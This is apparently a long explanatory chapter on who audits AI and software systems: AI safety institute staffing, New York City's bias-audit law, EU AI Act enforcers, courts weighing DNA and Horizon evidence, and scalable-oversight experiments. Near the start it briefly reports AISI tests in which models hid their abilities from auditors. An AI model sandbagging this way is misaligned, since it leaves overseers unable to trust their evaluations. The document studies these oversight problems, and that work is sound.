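A small institute can't afford full-time specialists in everything. It could hire engineers first, then borrow biologists from public laboratories when it needs them. Kenya's experience supports this order, because its staff had useful knowledge of fraud but there is no record that they could run the tests themselves. AISI has made some of its testing software free to use, so new institutes don't have to build everything. The borrowed specialists should help design the tests as well as comment on the results, or the institute may find out too late that it measured the wrong thing.

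Governments will struggle to match the pay AI companies can offer. "You have to be a missionary to do this job," a policy expert told CNN about leading CAISI. Some people will accept lower pay for work that matters to them, particularly if it includes early access to new models and plenty of computing power, both of which AISI advertises. But the appeal depends on the work having some effect, so an institute that can't publish its reports or attend meetings with other agencies has less to offer them.

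Recruiting people who believe in the mission could also affect audit results. People who take a pay cut because they think AI is dangerous may find more real flaws because they look harder, but they may also raise more false alarms. People who hope to return to industry could miss more flaws and raise fewer false alarms. A manager could measure each group's detection and false-alarm rates with a test that includes both models with planted flaws and sound models.

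### What headcount doesn't show

A staff of 100 may include only three or four people who work on a given model. AISI lists seven research areas as examples of its work, from cyber attacks to AI's influence on people, and it also develops software and funds outside researchers. METR produced its assessment of Anthropic with two and a half people. A customer therefore learns more from the number of people who worked on an evaluation than from the size of the institute.

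The number of staff at a testing body is weak evidence of their skill. AISI's auditors did badly in its test with models that hid their abilities, and outsiders know this only because AISI published the results. If an institute has never tested its staff this way, nobody can tell from its staff list whether they are better or worse than AISI's.

An institute can also stop producing results because it loses access to the models it tests, however skilled its evaluators are. In 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. AISI itself cut off its staff's access to the most capable models while it dealt with the July incident. An institute needs both access to the models and staff who know what to look for.

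Models that anyone can download offer a way to separate an institute's skill from its access, because no company can withhold them. In July 2026, AISI reported on the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. If several institutes tested the same downloadable model with equal time and computing power, and without seeing one another's results, differences in their findings would be a much better measure of their skill than their budgets are. Planting flaws in some copies would make it possible to count how many each institute missed.

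## Enforcing audit rules as a regulator

A regulator that enforces an audit rule seldom tests a model itself. The law requires companies to hire an auditor, and the regulator reads the auditor's report and decides whether to accept it. It has to notice when an auditor got the figures wrong, measured the wrong thing or was too close to the company. It also has to find companies that never had an audit. New York City has enforced such a rule since July 2023, and a state review has shown how much the city missed.

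### What a New York bias audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, programs that score, classify or recommend people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

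The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 applicants for a sales job, and a manager interviews those who pass and hires some of them.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Passed the tool | 240 (40%) | 120 (30%) |
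| Hired | 24 (4%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| Impact ratio, tool alone | 1 | 0.75 |
| Impact ratio, whole process | 0.89 | 1 |

Suppose a hiring tool passes women on to interview three-quarters as often as men, but the manager hires a larger share of the women she interviews, so men are hired at a slightly lower rate overall. A regulator who sees only the figures for the whole process can't tell that the tool favours men. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone, the whole process or only part of it. They also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

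For tools that give each applicant a score, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither this measure nor an earlier version that compared average scores can reliably detect bias, because both ignore differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which suggests no bias. But if 18 of the top 20 scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, a woman's chance of an interview is one-ninth of a man's.

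The law doesn't require employers to reach a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and still comply. Some auditors look beyond the ratios. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes criteria for these audits that also cover the company's governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that mathematics alone doesn't capture the effects of bias. Two audits under the same law can therefore involve very different amounts of work.

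### One problem or seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results.

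If all 17 problems the Comptroller's staff found were real and included the one the department found, the department's detection rate was about 6%. Some of the 17 may be false alarms, but even if only five were real, the rate was no more than 20%. Both figures are rough because the Comptroller's staff may have missed problems too.

The review also provides little evidence about employers in general, because its 32 companies came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published audits. An employer that had ignored the law altogether wouldn't have been included. There may be many such employers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count by Groves and colleagues of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months. Some employers without a published audit presumably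 didn't use these tools, or used them in a way the law doesn't cover.

The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but many complaints would never have reached it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's public hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were misdirected. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

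### Was it a lack of skill?

In June 2025, the department's commissioner at the time told the City Council that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and that the city had given it no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department did consult the city's Office of Technology and Innovation when it wrote its rules, and held discussions with auditors, businesses and civil rights groups.

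The department had a formal Enforcement Workbook for its reviews and an arrangement with the technology office for advice on tools and compliance. The Comptroller found that staff had neither followed the workbook nor consulted the technologists when deciding whether companies had broken the law. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that staff often didn't ask the technologists whether the law covered a tool, although the department acknowledged its limited technical ability.

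One team found one problem and the other found 17, and the difference must come from how they did the reviews. Both teams applied the same law to the same companies and already had the list of those companies, so neither the wording of the law nor reliance on complaints can explain it. A careful reader with a checklist can notice that a company hasn't posted its results properly, but it may take a statistician to notice that an auditor used unsuitable data. The Comptroller's reviewers came from a division that checks how well public agencies are run, so they may not have been AI specialists either.

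Most of the gap therefore seems to come from poor procedure and too little effort rather than a lack of rare technical skill. These causes are hard to separate completely, because a reviewer who doesn't realise a method is odd has no reason to call a technologist. Understaffing may also explain some of the lack of effort.

The wording of the law and the reliance on complaints matter more for violations that neither team saw. The department's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer that gives the tool and an interview equal weight can decide that the law doesn't apply, and nobody outside the company is likely to find out. Applicants may not know that a tool rejected them, and even those who receive a notice can't see whether the auditor used the right data. If few people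 try to complain, the department will receive few complaints even with a working hotline.

### What the city has changed

Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technologists, strengthen its reviews of bias audits and monitor whether companies repeat the audits every year. It also agreed to interview companies, watch demonstrations of their tools and read the technical documents.

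The department declined to study why it received so few complaints, or to create a process for finding violations nobody had complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it said it might review some of them. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak because a department that misses most problems and doesn't receive most complaints would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

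The department has since gained money and a more aggressive commissioner, Samuel Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new Research and Analytics Division and a focus on algorithmic decision-making, and the firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The division could provide the statistical skill needed to review bias audits, if the department assigns it that work. *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026) gives the department's staff in May 2026 as 409, with permission to employ 561. It lists actions against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and a used-car dealer, among others, but doesn't mention Local Law 144.

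New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but it doesn't change the rules on bias audits. A bill before the council, Introduction 2602, would go further by requiring third-party validation before anyone markets, sells or deploys an AI system. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the bill doesn't adequately separate high-risk systems from low-risk ones. He also objects that several of the council's AI bills demand compliance with standards that don't exist yet. The Chamber represents businesses that would bear the cost, but without standards, a regulator would also have nothing to compare a validation report with.

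Connecticut's rule takes less skill to enforce. From October 2027, employers there must tell applicants and staff about automated tools, including each tool's purpose and the personal data it uses, but they don't have to commission a bias audit. An official can check the notice without knowing statistics. The notice doesn't show whether the tool is biased, although courts may consider evidence of testing in a discrimination case.

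### Europe's national authorities

New York gave enforcement to a department with no expertise in AI. To avoid this problem, the European Union's AI Act specifies what its regulators must know. Each member state must have at least one market surveillance authority, which acts against AI systems that break the rules, and at least one notifying authority, which appoints and monitors notified bodies. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 70*, these authorities must have enough permanently available staff with an "in-depth understanding" of AI, data and computing, cybersecurity, the protection of personal data, fundamental rights, and risks to health and safety. Staff must also know the relevant standards and law.

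States must review these needs every year. They also had to report to the Commission by 2 August 2025 on what money and staff their authorities have and whether these are adequate, and they must report again every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, a group of national representatives, which may make recommendations. Article 70 doesn't define "in-depth understanding", set a minimum number of specialists or require anyone to test them.

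States also had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) reported that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Each state must make one market surveillance authority its single point of contact. In March 2026, the Commission's list of these contacts covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026.

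| Progress by 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority designated | 9 |
| One designated, or plans announced or before parliament | 12 |
| Neither designated | 6 |

The number has probably risen since, because several states were well advanced. Poland's lower house had passed its law six days earlier, and the German cabinet had approved a draft in February. The ADAPT Centre's database of the authorities, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act*, is one place to check for later changes.

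These counts show only which authorities a state has named, and a named authority may still have nobody who can read a bias audit. The delay does less harm than it might have, because the main duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. But the Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and a state without a market surveillance authority has no body responsible for enforcing them under the Act.

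States also differ in how they divide the work. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities. Finland's authorities include its medicines and energy agencies. A medicines agency already understands the products it regulates, which would help with the X-ray program, but dividing the work among many bodies leaves fewer AI specialists for each. Article 70 lists seven areas of knowledge, so Ireland's 15 bodies would need 105 people if each hired a separate specialist for every area. The real need is smaller because one person can cover several areas and the bodies can share staff. Ireland planned to open a national AI office by August 2026 to coordinate the bodies.

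### Notified bodies and the scientific panel

For some products, a notified body checks the AI system before it goes on sale, and the notifying authority checks the notified body. The authority therefore has to decide whether the body is competent to judge AI, which is harder than comparing an audit with a list of requirements. If it appoints a body that lacks this competence, that body may approve many faulty products before anyone notices.

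The shortage of notifying authorities also limits the supply of notified bodies. In the Future of Life Institute's table for June 2026, only the nine states with both kinds of authority had a notifying authority. A testing company in any of the other 18 had no designated national authority to appoint it under the AI Act. Suppliers can look up notified bodies in NANDO, the Commission's public database, but an entry doesn't show how many products a body has the staff to assess.

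The EU AI Act classifies hiring tools as high-risk but generally lets providers assess their own compliance, without review by a notified body. A market surveillance authority that investigates a hiring tool may therefore have only the provider's account to read. New York City, by contrast, requires an independent auditor.

A national market surveillance authority that can't understand that account may ask the Act's scientific panel for help, though its state may have to pay for the experts' time under Article 69. Article 68 requires the Commission to choose panel members who have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and are independent of AI providers. Much of the panel's work concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, which the Commission's AI Office supervises centrally. The panel can warn the Office about serious risks and help develop ways to evaluate models.

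The panel could give a small country access to people it could never hire. But its members can only advise, not enforce the law, so an authority must first realise that it needs advice. The panel's experts on general-purpose models may also know little about recruitment.

### Working with few specialists

A regulator can make up for part of a shortage by asking auditors for the counts behind their ratios. In the sales example, an official could use a spreadsheet to recalculate both sets of ratios in a few minutes and see that the tool and the whole process give different results. For a tool that gives scores, the regulator could ask how many people from each group fall into each tenth of the range, which would reveal that men took 18 of the top 20 places. Filippi and colleagues' criticism of the median measure supports this request. The counts don't need to include names, though very small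 groups may need some protection.

If the counts in an audit are wrong, its results will be unreliable even if the arithmetic is correct. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for an audit firm and built software for these audits, include data requirements and data reliability among the challenges they met (*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, 2025). The regulator should ask where the data came from, and which applicants the auditor left out and why.

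The regulator should also redo a random sample of audits. The Comptroller's review is the best evidence for this, because a second look at the same 32 companies found many more potential problems. If 10% of audits have a serious fault, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). Unlike a list of companies from outside publications, a random sample can also be used to estimate how common faults are. For a few audits in the sample, the regulator should repeat the calculation from the employer's own records as well as reread the report.

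The regulator could test whether its staff would recognise the faults by mixing altered reports into the ones they review. One might use data that are two years old, and another might come from an auditor that the employer partly owns. The regulator should also include sound reports with unusual features, to measure how often staff object without good reason. This would cost much less than planting flaws in a model, because it only requires editing a document.

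Sharing experts between agencies can work, but New York's experience shows that an agreement to share them isn't enough. Staff also need a rule about when to consult them. The regulator could require a technologist's signature whenever staff decide that the law doesn't cover a tool, and on a random tenth of the audits they accept. The random checks are needed because staff who miss a technical fault won't know to ask for help. The technologists also need time set aside for this work, or it will compete with their other duties.

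Outside reviewers have already done some of New York's monitoring. Researchers identified the companies that the department checked, and the Comptroller's staff found most of the known problems. A regulator could pay for such work regularly, but many people who can do bias audits also sell them, so they may be reviewing a competitor or a possible client. University statisticians have fewer such conflicts and could review the methods while the regulator's staff check dates, independence and publication. If a regulator can afford only one of these measures, it should start with the counts, because a competent auditor already has them.

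## Judging AI explanations in court

A judge can't turn a case away because the evidence is technical. When a party offers an algorithm's output, or an explanation of it, the judge decides whether to admit it as evidence. If the judge admits it, the judge or a jury then decides how much to believe it. Few judges could test the system themselves, so they depend on what the parties present.

Suppose the hospital's X-ray program misses a patient's pneumonia and the patient sues the supplier in an American federal court. The supplier's engineer offers the heatmap as proof that the program examined the right part of the lungs. The judge has to decide whether the jury should see it.

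### The American reliability test

For 70 years, American courts mostly followed *Frye*, a 1923 case that set the test of whether scientists in the field generally accepted a method. The Supreme Court changed the test for federal courts in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. In that case, two families blamed their children's birth defects on Bendectin, a drug for nausea in pregnancy. According to *A scientist’s take on scientific evidence in the courtroom*, their case first failed because their expert's claims didn't meet the *Frye* standard.

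*Medical Causation and Expert Testimony* lists the four factors that *Daubert* gave judges instead:

- whether anyone has tested the method, or could
- whether it has been through publication and peer review
- its known or potential error rate
- whether other experts in the field accept it.

Judges may consider other factors, and a method can fail on one factor and still be admissible. According to *Decisional Dimensions in Expert Witness Testimony*, the larger change was that judges now had to understand the expert's claims and methods themselves. Under *Frye*, they could rely on what scientists thought.

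Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets four requirements for expert testimony. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets all of them.

| Rule 702 requirement | What the judge could ask about the heatmap |
|---|---|
| It will help the judge or jury | If the heatmap is brightest over the lungs, does that make it more likely that the program was working properly? |
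| It rests on sufficient facts or data | How many X-rays did the supplier test, and did any come from this hospital? |
| It comes from reliable principles and methods | Does the heatmap change when someone scrambles the network's settings? |
| It applies them reliably to this case | Did the engineer use the same version and cut-off that read this patient's X-ray? |

Anyone can ask these questions, but judging the answers is harder. The engineer could truthfully say that the heatmap method is published, widely used and passes the randomisation test. That covers three of the *Daubert* factors, and a busy judge might stop there. But the heatmaps in Chapagai and colleagues' study also passed the randomisation test, and they were little help in spotting errors.

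A program's error rate is just as easy to misread, because it varies between groups of patients. A judge who asks for the error rate of a program like the pneumonia network will probably hear the figure from the hospitals where it was trained, which is lower than the figure from other hospitals.

### How well judges understand the test

In *Asking the gatekeepers*, Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. They assessed whether the judges understood each *Daubert* criterion by asking how they would apply it. Most judges supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate. Only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to a test that could prove it wrong. The judges gave most weight to general acceptance, the least demanding criterion for them to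 apply.

The survey is 25 years old, and judges had to explain falsifiability to an interviewer, which is harder than following an argument about it with written briefs and a week to think. Even so, almost none of them could explain error rate, the criterion that matters most for an AI system.

Recent surveys have instead measured whether judges have had training in AI. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 and received 112 responses. Of the 108 who answered the question about training, 39% said their court administration had offered it, and about three-quarters of those had attended. Among district judges, who preside over most federal trials, 17% had attended. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) gives a margin of error of about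 nine percentage points for the whole sample and a larger one for each type of judge.

State courts look similar. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026) surveyed 116 judges and other court staff. Of these, 39% said their court provided AI training, and 11% said it was also compulsory for their role. About a third said they weren't at all knowledgeable about AI. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reported that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges, although a few county courts in California did. On 24 November 2026, the Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced a standing committee on AI that will recommend training, among other things.

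These figures probably overstate how many judges have learned to assess AI evidence. Jaitley and colleagues asked about training in the use of AI tools, which judges mostly use for legal research. A judge who has learned to check a chatbot's citations may still not know what a validation study is. Much of the guidance also focuses on using AI tools. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), written by a group that includes several judges, gives judges and their staff non-technical advice on using AI responsibly. The Federal Judicial Center's *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges* (2023) is more useful here because it also discusses the judge's role in deciding whether to admit AI evidence.

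### When nobody can explain the machine

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses. It isn't clear that the rule covers a police officer who runs a face recognition program and reads out the result, and who may know nothing about how the program works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, says that no rule squarely prevents an officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

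The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The proposal was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and a few thought there was no problem to solve yet. In U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), one witness said he or she had searched the case law and found no attempt to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence without experts was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. These claims could both be true, because some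 AI evidence, such as face recognition, isn't generative, and a search of reported cases will miss evidence that nobody challenged.

Other critics feared the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward and kept working on a new draft, which covers only "artificial intelligence" and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof of reliability, which commenters suggested might include unbiased validation tests. That exception is sensible because a good test on relevant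 cases can be better evidence than an expert's plausible account of a network nobody fully understands, but the judge would have to be able to recognise a good test.

The rule is now stalled. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for over three years. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee's parent body sent the rule back for more study in June. The committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

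Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what another person told them, and he would extend this rule to the output of AI systems, with exceptions for the kinds of AI evidence that should be admitted. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin's approach would at least exclude AI evidence by default, but a judge would still need to know something about a system to decide whether it deserved an exception.

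The committee is also considering a separate rule for deepfakes, where the dispute is whether a recording is genuine. These disputes may still be rare in federal courts. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed in January had seen a party challenge a recording as a deepfake. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that Ontario is drafting civil rules on both subjects and that it expected to have a text in November 2026.

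### A DNA program in New York

Two older cases show what can happen when courts trust software that the other side can't examine. Programmers wrote the rules in both systems, so both should have been easier to check than a neural network.

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) for DNA samples that mix material from several people, such as a swab from a gun. FST calculated a likelihood ratio at each of several places in the genome, then multiplied the ratios. Each ratio is the probability of the laboratory's results if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture, divided by their probability if an unknown person's DNA is there instead. A product above 1 favours the prosecution, and one below 1 favours the defence.

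State scientific advisers approved FST in 2010, and the laboratory then used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. Defence lawyers asked for the source code but didn't get it for over five years. Many judges admitted the results anyway. New York's courts still follow *Frye*, so the main question was whether scientists accepted the method.

Brooklyn judge Mark Dwyer heard experts from both sides and excluded FST in *People v. Collins* (2015). He called FST a "black box" because defence experts couldn't run it on their own theory of the case. His decision didn't bind other judges.

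In 2016 Valerie Caproni, the federal judge in *United States v. Johnson*, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who specialised in forensic software, found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. The function discarded data from places in the genome where the DNA variants in the sample were so common that nearly everyone has at least one of them.

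Discarding data can hurt a defendant. Suppose the ratios at three places are 20, 10 and 0.1, which multiply to 20. If the program drops the third place, the only one that favours the defence, the product rises to 200.

*The Right to Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews et al., 2019) measured the function's effect on samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The function discarded data in 104 of 439 samples and skewed results towards including people whose DNA wasn't in the sample. The judges who had admitted FST didn't know about the function. The laboratory defended its work, and the finding doesn't show that any particular defendant was innocent. In 2020, New York's highest court ruled in *People v. Williams* that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting FST results, but it let the conviction stand because the error had not affected the outcome.

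The state's advisers and the experts in *Collins* knew a great deal about DNA, but the fault came to light when someone who knew software read the code. Reading the X-ray program's code would reveal less, because a neural network's code shows how it calculates but not what it has learned. An auditor in Adams's role would need the trained network, some test X-rays and permission to experiment.

### The Post Office and Horizon

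From 1999, Britain's Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu. The subpostmasters who ran local branches had to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. The Post Office often treated a shortfall as evidence of theft or false accounting, and more than 900 people were prosecuted, mostly by the Post Office itself.

A change in the law made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, criticised it as impractical. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster could try to rebut this presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence.

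Lee Castleton had no lawyer when he challenged the Post Office's Horizon accounting software in court. In 2007 a civil judge found that Horizon had been working properly, and Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000. Seema Misra had a computer expert at her criminal trial in 2010. He suggested faults that might explain her shortfall, but he didn't have the records he needed to show that any of them had occurred. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution, and the jury convicted Misra.

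A civil case, *Bates v Post Office*, finally established the faults. An outside investor paid for the 555 claimants' lawyers and for an expert who could work through Fujitsu's records of known errors. That expert and the Post Office's own expert wrote joint statements setting out where they agreed. Former Fujitsu staff also testified. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. He described the Post Office's denials as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

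Horizon could have handled nearly every transaction correctly and still have caused many of the shortfalls that reached court. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit monthly accounts, or 120,000 sets a year. If a bug creates a false shortfall in one set in 10,000, there will be 12 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 12, half of the accused are innocent, even though the system is correct for 99.99% of accounts. The courts needed to know how likely a bug was once a shortfall had appeared, and they couldn't work that out from the system's general reliability.

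The presumption remained in force after the scandal. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat evidence produced by software, and accepted replies until April. A lawyer with a case involving such evidence should check whether the law has changed since then.

### Can the other side supply the knowledge?

One traditional view is that judges don't need much technical knowledge, because each side has a reason to find the weaknesses in the other's evidence and the judge only has to follow the argument. The Supreme Court relied on this reasoning in *Daubert*, where it called "vigorous cross-examination" and "presentation of contrary evidence" proper ways to attack shaky evidence that a judge has admitted.

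The two scandals partly support this view, since experts hired by one side exposed the flaws in both systems. But this took more than five years with FST and nearly 20 with Horizon. The material available to the challengers made a large difference.

| Case | Expert for the challenger | What the expert could examine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castleton (2007) | None | – | Judge accepted Horizon's figures |
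| Misra (2010) | Yes | Some records | Conviction |
| Collins (2015) | Yes | Published studies, but no source code | Judge excluded FST |
| Johnson (2016) | Yes | Source code | Expert found the undisclosed function |
| Bates (2019) | Yes | Records of known errors | Judge found that Horizon had caused shortfalls |

Five well-known cases are not a fair sample, and *Collins* shows that good experts can sometimes persuade a judge without full access. But adversarial procedure can't do much for a judge when one side has no expert to say what to doubt, as in Castleton's case, or has an expert who can't prove his doubts because he has nothing to examine, as in Misra's.

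Winning can also be very expensive. The claimants in *Bates* settled for £57.75 million, and most of it went to their lawyers and funders. A person disputing a refused loan will rarely find an investor willing to pay for a case like that.

### What Europeans can demand

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions such as credit refusals, and they can ask for it before they start a lawsuit. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what they are owed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer asked how the check worked.

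The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that the company could instead say how much different personal data would have changed the result, for example that a higher income would have led to a better score.

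Companies often reply that their methods are trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't require that trade secrets always come first.

This is an improvement for customers, because a company can no longer avoid scrutiny just by claiming secrecy. But a judge or an official now has to understand the formula well enough to know which parts a customer needs and whether the simple explanation is true. Bordt and colleagues argue that a company whose interests conflict with the customer's may also have many true explanations to choose from. The authority could ask to see how the company chose its explanation, and could change a few inputs to check that the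 score changes as the company says it will. If the authority has no one who can do this, it may have to trust the company.

### Comparing the remedies

Opposing experts have the best record in these cases, so paying for them is an obvious place to start. Johnson's lawyers were federal public defenders, which shows that a defendant needn't be rich to get a good expert. When the code is secret, judges can do what Caproni did at first and let the expert read it under an order not to disclose it. She later lifted that order and the code became public, which allowed Matthews and colleagues to do their study. Publication lets outsiders look for faults that the expert missed, while confidential access helps one defendant.

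**Court-appointed experts** work for the judge. Federal Rule of Evidence 706 allows them, and the parties may question them and still call their own experts. They suit cases where only one side can afford an expert. American judges have rarely appointed them. In a Federal Judicial Center survey published in 1993, only about one in five federal trial judges had ever done so. A judge who doesn't understand the subject may also choose badly, and may then accept whatever the expert says. In the case of the X-ray program, a court-appointed radiologist could easily miss a fault that a statistician would find. The judge should establish what kind of fault is in dispute before choosing an expert, and should let both parties see the expert's tests as well as the conclusions.

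**Specialist courts** let judges build up experience. Fraser was an experienced judge of the Technology and Construction Court, which hears many disputes about computer systems, and he went through the bugs one by one in his long judgment. It is hard to know how much his background mattered, because he also had far better evidence than earlier judges. Specialist courts would not hear many of the cases that matter most, because DNA results and face matches usually come up in ordinary criminal trials about something else. Moving every such trial to a special court would be impractical.

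Training reaches all judges and is fairly cheap, but a short course is unlikely to turn a judge into an auditor. It could more realistically teach judges to notice when they need help. A test would show whether the course worked, which attendance figures can't. Judges would review short expert reports, some with a planted fault such as an error rate from the wrong population.

**Interpretable models** would leave less to explain. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, law professor Brandon Garrett and computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argue that the criminal justice system should generally use models simple enough for people to follow. They reject the common assumption that this means giving up accuracy. Their case is strong for predicting reoffending from a few facts, such as age and criminal record, because a short scoring checklist can do about as well as a complicated model. A judge could add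 up the points by hand and notice if one was wrong. It's less certain that equally simple models can match the best systems at recognising faces.

A simple model also has to be open to inspection by the people it affects. FST multiplied ratios and Horizon added up money, both easy to understand in principle, but neither defendants nor judges could see what the software did in practice. Even with full access, people can misread a simple model, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread their charts. A court that requires interpretable models should therefore also require that the other side be able to run them, and should pay for an expert when a defendant can't afford one.

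## When the system is more capable than its auditor

An auditor can check a program that looks for pneumonia on X-rays by asking radiologists to read the same X-rays. But suppose the supplier has an AI model write each new version of the program, along with a 300-page technical argument that the version is safe. If nobody the hospital could hire can follow the whole argument, choosing auditors more carefully won't solve the problem.

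Scalable oversight means using AI to help weaker judges supervise stronger systems. The hospital's auditor might question the model about its argument, ask another model to look for mistakes, or have two models debate whether the argument is sound. It's hard to test these methods on arguments nobody can check, because there is no way to tell whether the auditor reached the right verdict.

### Sandwiching

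In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed an experiment that gets around this. Researchers choose a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, which puts them in much the same position as the hospital's auditor. The experts then score the result and find mistakes that nobody would have noticed in a real audit.

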